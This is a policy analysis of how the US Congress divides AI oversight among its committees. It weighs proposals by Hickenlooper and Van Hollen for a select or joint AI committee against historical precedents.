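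| NIST, including CAISI | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Civilian research at the national laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Hacking law, copyright and competition law | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Homeland security and civilian cyber defense | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security |
| Military uses and nuclear weapons work | Armed Services | Armed Services |
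| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Export controls on chips | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
| Effects on workers | Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | Education and Workforce |
| Money for federal agencies | Appropriations | Appropriations |

This division can be awkward, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, shows. It would create a testing program at the Energy Department, but the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, presumably because it regulates companies that sell AI. The Energy and Natural Resources Committee, which oversees the department's civilian laboratories, therefore has no formal role, even though the bill could give those laboratories a large new task. That committee did receive the Department of Energy AI Act of 2024.

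The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. A double referral lets more specialists examine a bill but gives more chairs a chance to delay it. It also doesn't ensure that related bills fit together. The Science Committee approved Obernolte's CAISI bill a month before he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a separate office. If both bills became law as written, the two offices would have to work out how to divide their responsibilities.

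Party leaders can favor one committee over another. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, planned to look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, for AI legislation, according to the Miami Herald. This gave Guthrie strong influence over the proposals from Obernolte and Trahan.

Senators knew about the problem before 2026, and it was one reason they held the Insight Forums. In its 2024 roadmap, the Senate AI Working Group also advised committees to consider how AI interacts with other new technologies, to avoid creating "tech silos". But the group left the next steps to those same committees.

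### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections and take control on January 3, 2027. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become Speaker of the House. Democratic committee chairs will then decide which AI bills to take up and will have subpoena powers that Casar and his colleagues lacked in the summer.

The majority party usually makes its most senior member on a committee the chair, so Maria Cantwell would replace Ted Cruz at Senate Commerce, and Zoe Lofgren would take over House Science. Both have worked on AI for years, and Cantwell already has a framework for federal testing. But the parties still have to settle committee assignments. Some Democratic senators were bargaining over committee seats and leadership posts shortly before the party chose its leader on December 1, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic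 leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

Some Democrats had wanted a new committee before they won. In September, Ben Ray Luján, the New Mexico Democrat who sponsored the TEST AI Act, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). He argued that Congress needed a dedicated body to keep pace with AI. House Democrats were also starting to plan a select committee with subpoena power in case they won the chamber, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites.

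Creating a new committee is one of the few steps on AI that Democrats could take without President Trump's approval. Either chamber can create its own select committee by resolution, which doesn't need his signature. A Democratic House majority could do this without Republican votes. In the Senate, the resolution could need 60 votes to overcome opposition. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, so they might need at least four Republican votes.

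### Hickenlooper's letter

Hickenlooper wrote to Chuck Schumer, who had led the Senate Democrats for nearly a decade, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was challenging him for the post. In the letter, released by the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper (2026), he complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". The plan should:

- support independent evaluation of AI by outside organizations
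- reduce national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons
- set clear rules to hold AI companies accountable

He also wanted the Senate to examine how to promote competition and openly available models, and to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human control. Three days earlier, he had said that frontier models need regulation, as nuclear weapons and airplanes do, according to Gioino's *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (2026).

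His request for a committee was more tentative. He wrote that Democrats "should consider" one with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up, and that it could complement the existing committees. He did not specify its size, party split or duration, or whether it could issue subpoenas or report bills. These details would determine whether it became a powerful committee or mainly a place for hearings.

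Hickenlooper also argued that a constant spotlight on AI would help make Democrats the party that Americans trusted on the subject. That partisan argument suited a letter to candidates for party leader, but it could put off Republicans whose votes the committee might need and make it easier for companies to dismiss the committee's findings as campaign material. Luján's bipartisan version would be more likely to avoid both problems.

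### Van Hollen's joint committee

Van Hollen's reply proposed a different body, a joint committee with members from both the Senate and the House. In *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*, Giella (2026) reports that Van Hollen would bring bipartisan AI bills to the Senate floor, set up the bipartisan joint committee, and have existing committees step up their oversight of the industry.

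Van Hollen argued that AI affects the work of every standing committee in the Senate. The joint committee would hear from a range of experts and help develop legislation that both parties could support. He also wanted to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The office would complement the committee because it could continue to provide technical expertise when the committee's members changed.

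A joint committee could spare witnesses from explaining the same incident to each chamber separately. It could also help the House and Senate agree on the text of a bill before each committed to its own version. However, both chambers would have to approve the committee, so it would be harder to create than a select committee in one chamber.

The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* also favors a committee of both chambers. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, wants Congress to act quickly on the danger of AI systems that automate AI research.

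### The case for one committee

The best argument for a select committee is that its members and staff could study AI full time. The Homeland Security, Commerce and Judiciary Committees each have many other duties. An aide who splits their time between airline safety and AI will find it hard to judge whether a company's test was any good. A specialist staff could learn from one incident and apply that knowledge to the next.

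After OpenAI's break-in, several groups of lawmakers separately sought answers from the company. A single committee could have gathered the answers and noticed if the company told different lawmakers different things.

The need to review classified information strengthens the case for a select committee. In September, Schumer sought a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). A single briefing for a hundred senators gives them little time to question the evidence. A select committee could hold regular briefings and employ aides with security clearances who remember what officials said at earlier ones.

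Senators have also been arranging to hear from outside experts themselves. Bernie Sanders planned a closed briefing for members of both parties in September. LaCasse lists the speakers as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. They are well informed, but Sanders chose them himself, and he wanted a pause in AI development. A committee with members from both parties would be more likely to invite experts who disagreed.

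### Delay, lost work and unclear powers

A new committee would take time to set up. The Senate would have to agree on its powers, party leaders would have to choose its members, and new aides might need security clearances. The existing committees could hold hearings and markups as soon as they were organized.

Members could also use the committee as a reason to wait. The Senate roadmap came eight months after the first Insight Forum and still left the existing committees to write the bills. A select committee that spent its first year writing a report could cause a similar delay.

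The existing committees also have knowledge that a new one would lack. The House Science Committee's staff, for example, know why members agreed to a $20 million limit for CAISI, and Cantwell's staff have considered which kinds of tests need classified knowledge. If leaders gave all AI bills to a new committee, its staff would have to learn this or reopen settled questions.

Hickenlooper tried to avoid such a conflict by proposing a committee that would complement the others, but that might leave it weak. Suppose the committee subpoenaed OpenAI's logs and concluded that every developer should isolate its dangerous tests from the internet. If it could not report bills, a member would have to introduce the recommendation as a bill, which the Commerce chair could ignore. If it could, the Commerce Committee would probably demand to review them, and then both committees could delay them.

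The need for subpoenas is a weaker argument for a select committee than it was in September, when Democrats were in the minority. From January, Democratic chairs in the House can use the powers of existing committees, and some plan to. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the AI inquiries that lawmakers have announced. Jeffries, for example, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

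### What earlier committees could do

In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee could investigate and recommend policies, but it could not amend or report bills. It has investigated technology companies. In April 2025, for example, it subpoenaed three Chinese telecommunications firms, published a report on the AI developer DeepSeek, and asked Nvidia about its chip sales.

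The committee's biggest legislative success depended on another committee. In March 2024 its chair, the Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, introduced a bill to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app or lose access to the American market. The bill went to Energy and Commerce, which approved it 50 to 0 two days later. The House passed it the following week, and a revised version became law in April.

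This shows that a select committee can influence legislation without the power to report it. But Energy and Commerce moved quickly because its leaders in both parties supported the bill. An AI committee could not count on similar support while lawmakers disagreed about state laws and about whether the government should be able to block a model. The House also has to renew its select committees every two years, so a later majority could end an AI committee by not renewing it.

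The Senate has a stronger model in its Select Committee on Intelligence, which it created in 1976 after investigations found that intelligence agencies had spied illegally on Americans. Although select committees are usually temporary, this one has lasted for 50 years, and it can report bills as well as investigate. It reserves seats for members of four other committees with an interest in its work, and those committees can ask to review bills that affect their own subjects. A similar AI committee could reserve seats for members of Commerce, Energy, Judiciary and Homeland Security, which would keep some of those committees' knowledge and give them less reason to resist the new committee.

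The Intelligence Committee does much of its work in private, so the public has to trust its members to question the agencies properly. An AI committee should avoid this weakness, because most AI products are commercial and their customers need some of the same information as senators. It would therefore need rules requiring it to publish its main findings and keep only the dangerous details secret.

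The closest precedent for Van Hollen's idea is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber. Unlike most joint committees, it could report bills, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it fully informed. Its members became experts on a secret and technical subject. But critics thought they had become too eager to promote nuclear power, and in 1977 Congress abolished the committee and divided its work among other committees. An AI committee could also become too close to the industry, particularly if it got most of its information from a few developers.

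### Schumer's plans for 2027

Senate Democrats reelected Schumer on December 1. He won by 38 votes to 12, according to two people who spoke to ABC News (*Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). The contest was about much more than AI, so the result doesn't show how many senators wanted a joint committee. Van Hollen promised to work with Schumer and can still promote the idea.

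Schumer's side had favored working through the existing committees. A spokesperson told Giella in November that Schumer had spent months developing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs and other senators, and wanted to "hit the ground running" in January. Using the existing committees would avoid the delay of setting up a new body, but it would leave Schumer and his staff to settle disputes among the chairs while handling the rest of the Senate's business.

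On December 7 Schumer set out a slower timetable for legislation. He put AI regulation at the top of a list of complex bills for later in 2027, after a first 100 days focused mainly on the cost of living (Rainey 2026, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*). Rainey's account of the speech doesn't mention a select committee. The later date weakens the argument about delay, because a committee created in January could hire staff and question developers for several months before the Senate took up a major bill.

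In the House, Jeffries may have advice sooner. Ted Lieu told the Miami Herald that a Democratic commission on AI would give Jeffries a framework by the end of 2026. As of early December, neither chamber had created a select or joint committee on AI, and Hickenlooper's proposal was only a suggestion in a letter.
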